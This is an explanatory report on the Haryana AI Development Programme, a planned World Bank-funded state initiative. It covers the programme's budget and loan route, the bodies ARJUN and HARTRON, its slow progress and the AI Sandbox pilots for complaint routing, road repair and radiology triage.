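# The Haryana AI Development Programme and the Chief Minister's Review

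## What the programme is, who runs it and who pays

On 8 April 2026 Nayab Singh Saini, the Chief Minister of the Indian state of Haryana, reviewed progress on the Haryana AI Development Programme (HAIDP), a three-year plan that the state is designing with the World Bank. Officials told him that the central government had approved an outline of the plan and that the full design would follow, according to a Press Trust of India report on Rediff, *Haryana's AI Programme Gains Momentum with World Bank Collaboration* (2026).

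Haryana is in northern India and borders Delhi on three sides. Gurugram, its main business city, is on Delhi's southern edge and has many technology and outsourcing firms. Panchkula, in the north, is next to the state capital, Chandigarh, and has many government offices.

Entrepreneur India's *Haryana to Host Global AI Centre with World Bank Support* (2024) reports that Saini discussed an AI centre with World Bank representatives in November 2024, in line with a manifesto commitment. In May 2025 the state cabinet approved the much wider AI Development Programme for 2025–2028, with an outlay of Rs 474.39 crore (Rs 4.74 billion; one crore is 10 million), according to The Week's *Haryana cabinet approves Rs 474 cr AI Development project*.

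### Five pillars and two centres

The programme's five pillars follow the areas of work of the IndiaAI Mission, the central government's AI programme. The pillar with the largest public target is skilling and workforce development. The cabinet spoke of training more than 50,000 professionals in AI, machine learning and data science. By the April review the target had risen to more than one lakh residents, but the outlay had not changed. Even if Haryana spent all of it on training, the amount per person would have fallen from about Rs 95,000 to about Rs 47,000, and the other four pillars also need money. Part of the training is to take place in an "AI Gurukul", named after the traditional Indian residential school. Saini told a World Bank delegation in August 2026 that the Gurukul would give young people skills that match future needs, and spoke of skill centres in every district, according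 to The Pioneer's *CM Saini discusses AI, data-driven governance with World Bank team* (2026).

Under startup financing and incubation, the state aims to support more than 100 young companies with mentoring and access to shared computers. This is a small part of what Haryana offers startups. Aparajita, a director in the state's information technology department, wrote in Elets eGov of a separate Rs 2,000-crore "fund of funds", which invests through other funds. Its size is more than four times the budget of the whole AI programme.

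Another pillar covers compute and datasets. "Compute" means the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models, and in April a World Bank team met private firms to discuss ways of buying it. Saini also wants departments to exchange records and pool them in a shared "data lake". The use cases and applications pillar covers government tasks, such as routing complaints, for which the state wants AI tools. Its main instrument is the AI Sandbox, a controlled setting in which outside teams test such tools before departments adopt them. The remaining pillar, ethical AI governance, is the vaguest, because neither the cabinet's announcement nor the account of the April review attaches a target or an institution to it. Neither source breaks down the Rs 474.39 crore by pillar.

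Haryana plans two centres. The Global Artificial Intelligence Centre is to open in Gurugram in partnership with NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. The Haryana Advanced Computing Facility is to open in Panchkula with Software Technology Parks of India, a central government body that supports software exporters.

It is less clear whose budget will pay for the two centres. The cabinet listed both as components of its Rs 474.39-crore plan, but the Press Trust of India described them in April 2026 as hubs the state was pursuing under the IndiaAI Mission. The central electronics ministry also has a Rs 1,160-crore scheme for 58 "AI Centres of Excellence" nationwide, and Haryana has chosen Gurugram and Panchkula for its own. Aparajita gives the cost of each as Rs 20 crore over four years, of which the ministry pays 40 per cent, the state 40 per cent and industry 20 per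 cent. Saini has mentioned two Centres of Excellence costing Rs 40 crore alongside the Gurugram centre and a Panchkula data centre, according to 5 Dariya News' *Haryana to Launch AI Sandbox* (2026). That total matches Aparajita's figures, so the Centres of Excellence are probably additional to the programme's two centres, but anyone reading the announcements could easily count one building twice.

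The same caution applies to counts of trainees. The ministry, through the skills arm of the IndiaAI Mission, is setting up data labs in government industrial training institutes and polytechnics to teach students the basics of data work and AI. In January 2026 it raised Haryana's allocation from six labs to 23. A future count of Haryanvis trained in AI will mean little unless it separates trainees funded by the national mission from those funded by HAIDP.

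### How a World Bank loan reaches an Indian state

The Department of Economic Affairs' *Guidelines for posing, implementation and monitoring of externally aided projects* (2005) bar state governments from putting proposals directly to foreign lenders such as the World Bank. They allow only the department, which is part of the central finance ministry, to negotiate terms.

The state first prepares a Preliminary Project Report, which outlines the objectives, tentative costs, the share each party will pay, an implementing agency and verifiable indicators. It submits the report through the central ministry responsible for the subject, which for AI is the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. A screening committee in the Department of Economic Affairs then examines it, and the department "poses" the proposals it accepts to a suitable lender, which decides whether to fund them. When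 the Ministry of Finance's *Ongoing Projects Financed by various Agencies* (2023) went to parliament, 121 proposals from across India were waiting for such decisions. Haryana's outline has passed the central government's part of this stage, and NITI Aayog, the central policy body that replaced the Planning Commission, has also cleared it. That made the programme eligible for a loan but did not commit the Bank to lending.

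The next document, the Detailed Project Report, is far more demanding. In it, the state must support its account of the problem with baseline data, identify who will benefit, compare alternative strategies and explain its choice. It must also include a work plan, a budget, a timetable, a risk analysis and a plan for evaluating the results. A reader would expect HAIDP's report to explain how the money is divided among the pillars and how the state arrived at the figure of one lakh trainees.

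World Bank staff then appraise the project, checking whether the design, the costs and the agencies in charge are sound. Negotiations follow, the Bank's Board of Executive Directors votes, and the parties sign. Haryana recently completed these steps for another project, a $300 million operation to reduce air pollution. The board approved it on 10 December 2025, according to the World Bank press release *India* (2025). Three months later, a joint secretary of the Department of Economic Affairs signed for India, the chief executive of ARJUN signed for Haryana, and the acting country director signed for the Bank (World Bank, 2026).

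Even after a loan is signed, the lender pays it out only as the project proceeds, and training projects have often proceeded slowly. Ministry of Finance figures show that Odisha, which signed for a $75 million Asian Development Bank loan for skills development in December 2018, had drawn 47 per cent of it five years later. Himachal Pradesh, which signed for $80 million for the same purpose in March 2018, had drawn 60 per cent. HAIDP is officially scheduled to run for only three years, from 2025 to 2028, and in August 2026 Saini was still asking the Bank to speed up its launch.

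The World Bank normally gives a project a public number well before its board votes. The World Bank's *Environmental and Social Commitment Plan (ESCP)* (2024) shows that the clean air project had one, P502491, by December 2024, a year before approval. Web searches turn up no World Bank project page or number for the AI programme. The Bank's own database may hold an entry that search engines miss, but for now outsiders have no public Bank document they can use to check what Haryana's officials say about the loan.

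### The split, and who repays

The World Bank is to fund 70% of the programme and Haryana 30%. Rupee amounts can be converted at about Rs 88.8 to the dollar, the rate for 30 September 2025 implied by the paired dollar and rupee balances in *International Borrowings* (2025), a statement by the state-owned renewable energy lender IREDA.

| Source of money | Share | Rs crore | US$ million |
|---|---|---|---|
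| World Bank | 70% | 332.07 | 37.4 |
| Haryana government | 30% | 142.32 | 16.0 |
| Total | 100% | 474.39 | 53.4 |

Aparajita's article wrongly treats the whole Rs 470–474 crore as World Bank assistance, though Haryana itself has to provide about Rs 142 crore of it. Entrepreneur India made a larger error in 2024, when it gave a figure of Rs 3,647 crore for the Global AI Centre, which is actually the cost of the clean air project.

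The Sandbox seems to stand outside the 70:30 arrangement, since the Press Trust of India reported that the Bank funds it fully.

The route through the Department of Economic Affairs suggests that HAIDP's money is a loan, although announcements call it "funding" and "support". Haryana's clean air project gives an idea of the usual mix: a loan of Rs 2,498 crore, Rs 1,065 crore from the state and a grant of Rs 83 crore, according to Outlook Business' *World Bank Approves $305Mn for Haryana's Clean Air Project*.

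Haryana would therefore repay the loan, because the central government borrows from the Bank and passes the money on to the state. For projects signed since 1 April 2005, it has done so "back to back", on the same terms that it receives, as a minister told the Rajya Sabha (2005), the upper house of parliament. The state also takes on the currency risk, which Rediff (2004) described while the central government was still drafting the change. If the Bank lent $37.4 million and the dollar cost 10 per cent more in rupees by the time Haryana repaid, the principal would cost about Rs 365 crore instead of Rs 332 crore. The 2004 draft included, as possible protections, a reserve built from savings on interest and a central fund that would cover depreciation in return for a charge.

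The interest rate would vary, because rates on such loans follow market reference rates that reset every three or six months, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Loans and grants-in-aids from International Financial Institutions* (2024). India no longer qualifies for the Bank's concessional lending. It borrows from the Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, whose loans are still cheaper than commercial ones, according to the Government of India's *Receipt Budget, 2025-2026* (2025).

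Haryana has 23.5 years to repay its clean air loan, including a six-year grace period before repayments of principal begin. On the same day, the Bank's board gave the neighbouring state of Uttar Pradesh ten years, including two of grace, for a project of almost the same size and purpose. It is unclear why Haryana's loan is so much longer. A circular from the Ministry of Water Resources (2024) says there is now also a seven-year option at a slightly lower rate. It also says the Bank's commitment fee, a charge on money it has promised but not yet paid out, now has a four-year grace period from the date of approval, which would help projects that start slowly.

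The loan is small by the standards of external borrowing for state projects. The central budget for 2025–26 allowed for Rs 22,135 crore of such loans, and the Bank's entire share of HAIDP would be 1.5 per cent of that one year's figure. Haryana can surely afford the debt, but whether the programme justifies it depends on the results of its training, startups and computing.

### ARJUN and HARTRON

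When the cabinet approved the programme, it also approved a special purpose vehicle, a separate body that a government creates for a defined job, to carry out externally funded projects. This became ARJUN, the AI for Resilient Jobs, Urban Air Quality and Next-Gen Skills Council. Its name combines AI and air quality because it handles both HAIDP and the clean air project. In December 2026 the Hindi-language newspaper Punjab Kesari again reported that both would go through ARJUN.

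The Haryana State Electronics Development Corporation (HARTRON), the state's technology company, is the programme's nodal agency, which means it leads and coordinates the work. It is also handling the two Centres of Excellence under the national scheme.

J. Ganesan, a civil servant, is both managing director of HARTRON and chief executive of ARJUN. In an interview for ThePrint's *What is the Haryana AI Sandbox* (2026), he named the Chief Minister as ARJUN's chairman. Outlook Business named someone else in its report on the clean air loan, so the chairman may have changed, or ARJUN may have more than one governing tier. Accounts also conflict on when ARJUN was set up. 5 Dariya News reported that Saini promised in 2026 that the state would constitute ARJUN, which is hard to reconcile with its chief executive having signed a World Bank agreement that March.

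If Ganesan is right that Saini chairs the body that has to deliver the programme, the April review was less of an outside check than it sounds. The advantage of having him as chair is that a chief minister can order a reluctant department to hand over data or staff, which an agency head usually cannot do. But independent scrutiny then has to come from elsewhere, chiefly the central ministries, the World Bank and the state's auditors.

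Staffing is a more practical worry. The Department of Economic Affairs' guidelines require a project team that is accountable for time and cost and has no other duties, and Ganesan holds several posts besides these two. That does not necessarily break the rule, since a full-time team can work under a chief who has other posts. The consultancy GDi Partners helps ARJUN, and Saini has spoken of enlarging both ARJUN and its programme management unit. There is no public figure for how many people work full time on the AI programme rather than on clean air.

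## What official records show about its progress

In the two years after the first talks, Haryana's cabinet approved the AI programme, the central government approved an outline of it, and the state set up a body to run it. Web searches found no report that Haryana has submitted the full design, that the World Bank has approved or signed a loan, or that the programme has spent any money.

Nearly all public information about the programme's progress comes from state government statements, and much of it reached readers through the Press Trust of India (PTI), a news agency. The Week and Rediff, for example, both printed PTI's text. Agreement between such outlets confirms what officials announced, but it isn't independent evidence that the announcements were accurate.

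### From the first talks to an approved outline

Saini met World Bank representatives in Chandigarh on 29 November 2024 and discussed the AI centre, a scheme to link rivers for irrigation, and the Haryana Clean Air Project. The Pioneer's *Global Artificial Intelligence Centre to be set up in Hry* (2024) gives a cost only for the clean air project, Rs 3,647 crore.

The false figure for the AI centre came from the clean air project. Entrepreneur India put that project's figures in a subheading directly under a headline about the AI centre, although the body of its article attributed them correctly.

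The Tribune's *Global AI centre to come up in Haryana with World Bank support* reported that Haryana "will soon be home to" the centre. Nineteen months later, in June 2026, Saini still described it as under way.

The single centre grew into a programme in about five months. On 5 May 2025, the cabinet approved the Rs 474.39-crore plan and, at the same meeting, the special purpose vehicle that became ARJUN. The next dated step was in January 2026, when the Department of Economic Affairs approved the Preliminary Project Report, which two other central bodies had already cleared.

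During those eight months, Haryana finished its outline and three central bodies examined it. PTI gave no date for Haryana's submission, so it is unclear which step took longer. If "2025–2028" means financial years, which run from April to March in India, about a quarter of the three-year programme had passed by the time the outline was approved.

### The April review

A World Bank team visited Panchkula on 6 and 7 April 2026. On the first day, government departments were asked to identify tasks that AI might help with. They had 15 days to reply, until about 21 April. Officials would then choose the priority use cases for the AI Sandbox.

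On the second day, the Bank's team held a roundtable with private firms. They discussed how the state might procure computing power, train people and set up startup incubation. PTI did not name the firms, though their names would be useful because a company that sells computing capacity or courses has an interest in how the state buys them.

The roundtable covered the work of three of the programme's five pillars. Eleven months after the cabinet had fixed the budget, the state and the Bank were still collecting views on how those pillars should work. This isn't necessarily a fault, since consultation is part of designing a project, but the cabinet chose the total before anyone had settled much of what the money would buy.

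Saini held his review the next day. Officials told him about the January approval, and an official statement said they expected to submit the Detailed Project Report in June. The statement also gave the targets of more than one lakh (100,000) trainees and 100 startups. PTI reported no new order from Saini at the meeting and no figures for money spent, people trained or startups supported.

The only completed step in the PTI report is the central government's approval of the programme's outline, so Rediff's headline that the programme "gains momentum" seems to overstate its progress. Rediff's page carries a disclaimer that software may generate headlines and summaries. Daily Excelsior published the same text under a plainer headline, *Haryana CM reviews progress of Rs 474-cr AI development programme*.

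The June deadline was ambitious because it left less than three months after the roundtable to turn its discussions into a full design with costs, a timetable and an evaluation plan.

### The June review and the August meeting

Saini reviewed the AI programme again on 20 June, this time together with the clean air project. He said there would be reviews every three months to keep both projects on time. 5 Dariya News did not mention the Detailed Project Report in its account of the meeting, though officials had expected to submit it that month. Much of the account concerns electric buses, charging stations and crop burning.

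The headline describes ARJUN as still to come, although the World Bank had praised Haryana for setting it up as early as December 2025. Saini may have meant that ARJUN would get a fuller structure or more staff, or the reporter may have misunderstood.

The same headline describes the launch of the AI Sandbox as upcoming, but The Tribune's *Haryana to use AI to resolve its civic crises* reports that Saini launched it at an event in Gurugram. Both accounts can be right only if the Gurugram event came after 20 June.

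The reported costs also conflict. 5 Dariya News reported that 500 electric buses would cost Rs 90 crore, or Rs 18 lakh each. Outlook Business had earlier given the cost of 500 buses in the same four cities as Rs 1,513 crore, or about Rs 3 crore each. The lower figure may cover only part of the cost, but the article doesn't say so. The June account is therefore reasonable evidence that the meeting took place and that regular reviews were promised, but much weaker evidence of how far any component had got.

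On a three-month cycle, the next review would have been due around 20 September. Web searches turn up no report of one, though Saini could have held it without publicity.

Saini met a World Bank delegation in Chandigarh on 5 August, according to Rediff's *Haryana CM Discusses AI, Digital Governance With World Bank* (2026). The Pioneer reported that he urged the Bank to speed up the AI programme's launch. In June, 5 Dariya News had described the AI and clean air projects as already "launched in the state". Saini's request is better evidence than the June report, because he had no reason to ask for a launch that had already happened.

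His request also does not show who was causing the delay. The last step with a public deadline was Haryana's Detailed Project Report. If the state had not finished it by August, the Bank could have done little to move faster. If the state had submitted it on time, the delay was probably in Delhi or at the Bank.

At the same meeting, Saini also suggested a new AI model dedicated to Haryana, which would understand the state's laws, rules and procedures and help officials make decisions. The Pioneer gave no cost for it and did not say whether it would be part of the programme. Including it within the Rs 474.39 crore would take money from something else and, if the programme's design were already finished, would require changing it.

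The Bank's officials planned to present the Sandbox at the Korea Digital Summit from 19 to 22 October and invited Saini to attend. The Sandbox has its own funding from the Bank, so it could go ahead while the larger programme waited for a loan.

### Is there a loan yet?

There is no known report that the AI loan has been approved. It would be surprising if the state had secured the loan without announcing it, because Haryana and the Bank both tend to publicise approvals. The Bank issued press releases when its board approved the clean air loan and again when the parties signed. On the day of the June review, Saini announced that the Bank had approved Rs 4,000 crore for a water conservation project, according to Punjab Kesari.

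The status of the Detailed Project Report is harder to judge, since a state can send a document to Delhi without telling the press. Haryana did issue a statement when a state committee approved the draft report for the clean air project, which sets some precedent, but the lack of a statement about the AI report doesn't prove that it is unfinished.

Spending is the hardest part to establish from outside. The state may have spent money even if no loan has arrived. ARJUN has a chief executive and outside consultants, who are presumably paid, and Haryana could start work with its own 30 per cent share before receiving any loan.

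The most recent evidence is from 6 December 2026, when Punjab Kesari reported that a special administrative body would now carry out the AI and clean air projects. The cabinet had approved this body, ARJUN, in principle 19 months earlier. The report's use of the future tense, like the other evidence, suggests that the main programme had not started.

### Who counts towards the training target

The programme's best-known number has changed since the cabinet approved it, and so has the description of the people it covers.

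| Date | Number | Who | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 50,000 | Professionals | AI, machine learning and data science |
| April 2026 | Over 100,000 | Residents | AI |
| December 2026 | 100,000 | Youths | AI |

These groups overlap, but they are not the same. A 19-year-old student, for example, would count as a resident and a youth, but probably not as a professional. The doubled target could mean that Haryana plans to train twice as many people to the same standard, or that it has admitted students and others who were not part of the original 50,000. The public accounts do not explain the change.

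"Youths" may also be Punjab Kesari's own word, since it comes from a headline. But Saini has described the trainees in different ways. In June he said the AI Gurukul would teach children, and in August he said it would equip young people with skills for future needs.

The amount of training matters as much as the number of people trained. In 2025 the cabinet spoke of "workforce transition", which means helping people move into different work, and that usually takes more than a short introduction. Neither the cabinet's announcement nor the account of the April review sets a minimum number of hours, a test or a certificate, so "skilling" a resident in AI could mean a year's course or an afternoon's. Without such a requirement, the state could reach 100,000 people more easily by shortening the courses.

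Saini has made one promise about outcomes, saying in June that students trained under the initiative would easily find placements within a year. The promise is useful because it can be checked, but only if the state records who finishes, who finds work and what kind of work it is. A promise of placements makes little sense for schoolchildren, so the state would need to report them separately from adults who want jobs.

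Time is now a problem too. Training 100,000 people over three full years would mean training about 2,800 a month. If training began in December 2026 and the programme ended in March 2028, Haryana would need to train more than 6,000 a month. The state could extend the deadline, and probably will if the loan comes late.

### How the pace compares with the clean air project

The clean air project is the obvious comparison, since it has the same state, the same lender and the same implementing body.

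| Step | Clean air project | AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Bank first discloses the project | 14 February 2024 | No public record found |
| Talks between Saini and the Bank | November 2024 | November 2024 |
| Detailed Project Report | State committee approved a draft | Expected June 2026; no report of submission found |
| Bank's board approves the loan | 10 December 2025 | No report found |
| Signing announced | 13 March 2026 | No report found |

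The disclosure date comes from the page *Haryana Clean Air Program for Sustainable Development* in the Early Warning System, a database that tracks development banks' projects. The project reached the Bank's board almost 22 months after that date and was signed about three months later. The World Bank (2026) announced the signing in March.

If the AI programme had started on the same path in January 2026, when the central government approved its outline, it would reach the board in about November 2027 and signature in about February 2028. That would leave about a month before the end of the period in which Haryana planned to do all the work.

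This is probably too pessimistic as a forecast. The AI loan would be only an eighth the size of the clean air loan, and a smaller project should be quicker to appraise. The clean air project also needs nine departments to work together on measures ranging from buses to boilers. However, it belonged to a regional programme that the Bank was already running across northern India, which may have sped it up. The AI programme has no publicly known parent programme.

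The clean air project was also behind its own schedule. The Early Warning System lists 17 July 2025 as the date for the board's vote, but the board approved the loan nearly five months later. According to Outlook Business' *Haryana*, the state had planned to carry out the project over six years starting in 2024–25, so almost two of those years had passed before the signing.

The database lists the project as "Canceled", even though the Bank approved and signed a $300 million project with nearly the same name. The discrepancy remains unexplained, but the Bank may have changed the design and given the project a new number. If so, the 22 months cover two versions of the project, and a missing or cancelled number is not enough to conclude that a project was abandoned.

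The agreement signed in March included a computer system to help officials make decisions about air quality, but in August Saini was still asking for the Bank's cooperation in developing one.

The clean air project is easier to track in one respect, because the state already had planned spending figures for transport (Rs 1,688 crore), industry (Rs 563 crore) and agriculture (Rs 746 crore) when the board approved the loan. The plan included details such as Rs 20 crore for 200 charging stations, which outsiders can later count. A similar breakdown for the AI programme would let people compare the cost of each course or computing centre with the planned amount.

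### Borrowing, delay and outside checks

Saini's request in August is the closest thing in these accounts to an official admission that the AI programme was late. The request included no explanation or new date.

The borrowing is easier to defend than the delay. The Bank's loans for clean air and water and its planned share of the AI programme total about Rs 6,830 crore, of which AI accounts for less than 5 per cent. The other two loans are therefore a bigger concern for Haryana's debt. A more relevant criticism of the AI loan would be that the state set a budget and raised its training target without publishing a design that justified either.

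Official statements are good evidence of the government's decisions and targets, because the government sets both. They are much weaker evidence of results, since officials have an interest in favourable numbers and can choose what to count. Praise from the World Bank has a similar weakness, because the Bank paid for the Sandbox and helped develop it. Its presentation in Korea would therefore not be an independent assessment.

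The national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), is more independent, but its reports arrive late. Its *State Finances Audit Report of the Government of Haryana* (2026) covers the financial year 2024–25, which ended a month before the cabinet approved the AI programme. If the next report takes as long, the audit of the programme's first official year will appear in 2027. These reports examine the state's budget, debt and accounts. A separate evaluation would be needed to find out whether trainees learned anything or found work, and the state would have to start collecting data for it before the first course begins.

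## What the AI Sandbox pilots test

The AI Sandbox is further along than any other part of the programme. According to ThePrint, Saini opened it in Gurugram on 1 June 2026, so 5 Dariya News was out of date when it reported on 20 June that Haryana "would launch" one.

J. Ganesan, who runs both ARJUN and HARTRON, told ThePrint that the World Bank "offered us" the Sandbox while Haryana was working on its clean air and AI projects. Reports differ on who pays for it. Rediff (2026) reported in April that the Bank funds the Sandbox fully, but ThePrint describes it as part of the AI programme, which the Bank and the state are to fund 70:30. Ganesan also said the government would give the startups computing and data.

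The state calls the Sandbox a "test before invest" platform. Government departments often learn whether software works only after buying it. In the Sandbox, a company must show that its tool can handle one of Haryana's own problems before a department buys it. The company tests the tool separately from the live systems that pay pensions or send out repair crews.

Companies can gain more than money from the pilots. The World Economic Forum's *Shaping the AI Sandbox Ecosystem for the Intelligent Age* (2025) argues that sandboxes can help with gaps in access to data, computing and markets. A startup can't easily obtain thousands of complaint records or hospital scans on its own, so access to them may be the most valuable part of Haryana's offer.

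### From a department's problem to a pilot

Each project starts with a task that a department finds hard. After the April call for use cases, the state had a list of these tasks. MicroSave Consulting (MSC), which worked with the Bank and the state on the design, helped departments turn them into briefs for applicants.

MSC also reviewed the departments' data. This matters because a complaint-sorting tool typically learns from old complaints and the department each one went to. If clerks often picked the wrong department, the tool will learn to repeat their mistakes.

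Startups, technology companies, research institutions and consortiums can then apply. Departmental experts and programme committees compare the proposals and choose one provider for each use case, Elets eGov reported. MSC says the screening covers fit with the problem, technical feasibility, data readiness and responsible AI practices. The chosen team receives the data only after signing an agreement. It builds its tool in the Sandbox and tests it against defined criteria. A tool that passes can move to a pilot in a department, with World Bank money to help the team deploy it more widely.

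The committees therefore choose a provider based on proposals, before any applicant has worked with the data. Each problem will have only one tool in the Sandbox, although Ganesan's statement that the government would implement "the best solutions that come up" sounds like a contest between tools. Haryana could instead have given several teams the same old complaints, withheld the correct answers and picked the tool that sorted them best. That would have cost more and given more companies access to citizens' complaints and medical scans, so the state's choice is defensible. But the test can't show whether another company's tool would have done better. It can only show how the chosen tool compares with the way officials do the job today, and only if the state measures how well they do it.

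At little cost, the pilots could also compare purpose-built tools with general-purpose AI models, which can already read a complaint in Hindi or English and pick a department from a list. If a purpose-built tool does no better than one of these models, Haryana has little reason to pay for it.

The state invited proposals at the launch and planned to announce the winners at an AI summit in the third week of June. That left at most three weeks to write and judge the proposals, a schedule that favours companies with a product they can adapt.

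ThePrint reported that the teams will use "real government data", while MSC's description also allows for "representative" data, which could mean records that only resemble real ones. Such records are safer to share, but they tend to have fewer spelling mistakes and gaps, so a tool that does well on them may do worse on real complaints.

Reports of the launch use the word "pilot" both for tests in the Sandbox and for later tests in which officials use a tool in their daily work. Nobody acts on a tool's output while it is in the Sandbox, so its mistakes harm no one, but only the later tests can show whether repair crews reach potholes any sooner.

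### The five tasks

ThePrint identifies the final decision-maker only for roads, where an engineer still approves each work order. For the other tasks, the table lists the official who would normally decide. The launch reports include no measures of success, so those in the last column are suggestions.

| Task | Input | Output | Who decides | Possible measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint routing | Text of complaints | Department, urgency and links to similar complaints | Officer who handles the complaint | Share that reach the right department first time; days until the problem is solved |
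| Road defects | Photographs and locations | Severity of damage and a repair priority | Engineer who approves the work order | Days from first report to repair |
| Teacher deployment | Enrolment, dropout rates and geography | Suggested postings | Education officials | Number of schools with only one teacher |
| Radiology priority | Medical scans | Order in which to read them | Radiologist | Hours until a radiologist reads an urgent scan; urgent scans missed |
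| Water complaints | Complaints and their locations | Clusters that suggest a shared fault | Water engineer | Share of clusters where crews find a fault |

Complaint routing is probably the easiest to test, because the state has a large stock of old complaints. Jansamvad, its public grievance platform, receives tens of thousands a month, and officials spend much of their time sorting them. Many are mislabelled, and many repeat an earlier complaint by the same person. ThePrint gives the example of an elderly person in Hisar who writes that his pension is three months late and that he has complained before. The tool should mark his message as urgent, link it to similar ones from the district and send it to the right department.

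A second complaint from the same man is a sign that nobody has solved his problem, so it should move him up the list. But two pensioners in the same district may write almost identical messages, and if the tool links these as one complaint, an official may fix one pension and close both. A test should therefore count wrongly merged complaints separately from wrongly routed ones.

The road tool would work with Mhari Sadak, the state's app for reporting road damage. It would assess a photograph, record the location and count other complaints from the same stretch. In ThePrint's example, fifty other complaints in a week make the stretch a priority, and two hundred trigger an alert to engineers.

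Counting complaints favours busy roads. Suppose one driver in 2,000 reports a pothole. A road with 20,000 vehicles a day would produce 70 complaints a week, while a village road with 500 vehicles a day and equally deep potholes would produce fewer than two and never reach the threshold. Engineers could correct for this by dividing complaints by traffic. They could also use camera footage, which ThePrint mentions as another possible input, to find damage that nobody has reported.

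Some schools in Haryana have too many teachers while others have only one. A department can find those schools with a spreadsheet of enrolment and staff, so an AI tool for teacher deployment has to do something more, such as predicting where enrolment will fall or finding a set of transfers that fills the most gaps. Such a tool is hard to test on old records, because they show where officials posted teachers, not where they should have posted them. The transfers it recommends will help only if the department issues the orders and the teachers move.

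ThePrint and MSC describe the water task differently. According to ThePrint, the tool would group complaints by place so that officials could see when many came from one broken pipe. MSC calls the task "water quality risk intelligence" and places it in the Public Health Engineering Department. Contaminated water can look and taste normal, so a tool that relies on complaints would miss some of the most dangerous cases. A tool for water quality would need laboratory results, and officials would judge it by how often the supplies it flagged failed a test.

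MSC also adds tuberculosis (TB) screening to the radiology task. Screening means looking for one disease, often in people who don't feel ill, and following up a suspicious scan with a laboratory test, whereas sorting a queue means deciding which scans a radiologist should read first, whatever the illness. MSC wrote its account before applications opened, and the state may have narrowed the task later. Haryana has a separate TB drive that uses AI, with Rs 20.5 crore through a partnership with the BPCL Foundation and 150 molecular testing machines, according to Omnicuris. If the Sandbox includes TB, the state will need to keep its results separate from the drive's.

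### Would better sorting have helped Jai Bhagwan?

Ganesan opened his demonstration at the launch with the story of Jai Bhagwan, who lived in Bohar village in Rohtak district. He applied for an old age pension when he reached the qualifying age. His file went back and forth between offices, and he died before anyone acted on it. The case came to light in a review of complaints on CM Window, another state grievance platform. Ganesan said the Sandbox was an attempt to keep the system from losing more people like him.

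Saini made a similar point, saying, "For us, every application submitted by a citizen is not just a file," according to The Tribune's *Haryana CM Nayab Singh Saini launches AI Sandbox in Gurugram*.

Jai Bhagwan's story is powerful, but it doesn't fit the tool very well. His pension application got stuck, and none of the five tools handles pension applications. Social welfare is on the list of areas the state may add later. The complaint tool would have helped only if he or his family had complained while he was alive, and ThePrint's account doesn't say whether they did.

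Even then, the tool would have shortened only one part of the wait. If a complaint takes five days to reach the right office and the office takes 90 days to act, instant routing would cut the total from 95 days to 90. Ganesan describes a file moving up and down the chain of offices, which suggests that most of the delay came after the paperwork reached officials.

The tool might have been more useful if it had linked many complaints about late pensions from the same area. A senior officer might then have noticed that one office was failing and stepped in, which could have helped other applicants and perhaps Jai Bhagwan too. But the officer would still have had to find out why the files were stuck. If the state's records had his age or income wrong, for instance, the tool would have sent his complaint promptly to an office that relied on those records.

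A simpler remedy, which needs no AI, would be a time limit. The state could record when each pension application reaches an office and alert a senior officer if it is still there after, say, 15 days. If Haryana wants to use Jai Bhagwan's case to judge the Sandbox, the right measure is the time from a person's application to their first pension payment. The share of complaints that reach the right department is only an indirect guide to that wait.

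### What a good tool does to a queue of scans

District hospitals in Haryana have few radiologists and long queues of scans. An AI tool could look at every scan first and flag those that seem urgent. Its accuracy has two measures, sensitivity (the share of urgent scans it flags) and specificity (the share of non-urgent scans it does not flag).

In an invented example, a tool with 90 per cent sensitivity and 85 per cent specificity is used on 1,000 scans, of which 20 are urgent. It flags 18 of the urgent scans and 147 (15 per cent) of the other 980.

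| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 147 | 165 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 833 | 835 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 165 flagged scans, or 11 per cent, are urgent. The share is low despite the tool's 90 per cent sensitivity because non-urgent scans are so much more common that even a modest error rate among them produces many false alarms.

The tool can still be very useful. Suppose radiologists read 100 scans a day. If they read the scans in random order, an urgent one waits about five days on average. If they read the flagged scans first, they reach all 18 flagged urgent ones before the end of the second day. The average place of an urgent scan in the queue, including the two the tool missed, falls from about 500th to about 133rd.

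The two patients the tool missed wait almost a day longer than they would have without it, because their scans now sit behind all 165 flagged ones, at about 583rd in the queue on average. A fair evaluation would report their wait separately, because the improved average hides it.

Radiologists still have to read all 1,000 scans, so the tool saves them no work. A busy hospital might leave the other 835 unread to cut the work by more than four-fifths, but then nobody would find the two cases the tool missed. The tool would therefore be reasonably safe for deciding which scans to read first, but using it to skip scans would be dangerous even at the same error rate.

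A similar risk arises when scans arrive faster than the hospital can read them. If 100 scans arrive every day and radiologists can read only 90, the ten left over will always come from the unflagged pile, and some of those patients could wait indefinitely. A rule that every scan must be read within a week, for example, would prevent this, but only if the hospital had enough radiologists to follow it.

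The results also depend on which patients a hospital sees. If 100 of the 1,000 scans were urgent, the same tool would flag 225 scans, and 90 of those (40 per cent) would be urgent. A radiologist at that hospital would probably trust the flags, while one who found that nine in ten were false alarms might start to ignore them.

A small test can't measure sensitivity precisely. If a tool catches 18 urgent scans out of 20, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent. To measure it to within about five percentage points, a hospital would need roughly 140 urgent scans. If two scans in every hundred are urgent, the hospital would have to collect about 7,000 scans and have specialists establish the correct answer for each. If the Sandbox reports only that a tool is "90 per cent accurate", readers will also need to know how many urgent scans were in the test.

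### No published results yet

Web searches found no count of applicants, no names of chosen teams and no test results from the Sandbox. The winners were due in the third week of June, the same week as Saini's review on 20 June, but the 5 Dariya News account of the review doesn't name any. The state may have chosen the teams without publicity, and the work may be going well, but outsiders can't tell.

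Tools used elsewhere offer some guidance but few figures. The World Bank's *AI Use in Public Services* collects examples from governments, courts and companies. The closest to Haryana's complaint tool is Ethiopia's National Corruption Reporting System, which lets people report corruption anonymously and uses AI to find patterns and rank cases for investigators. The stated benefits are more reports, better reports and faster responses, but no figures are given. Even with figures, it would be hard to attribute the benefits to AI, because the system also made anonymous reporting easier, which alone could have increased the number of reports.

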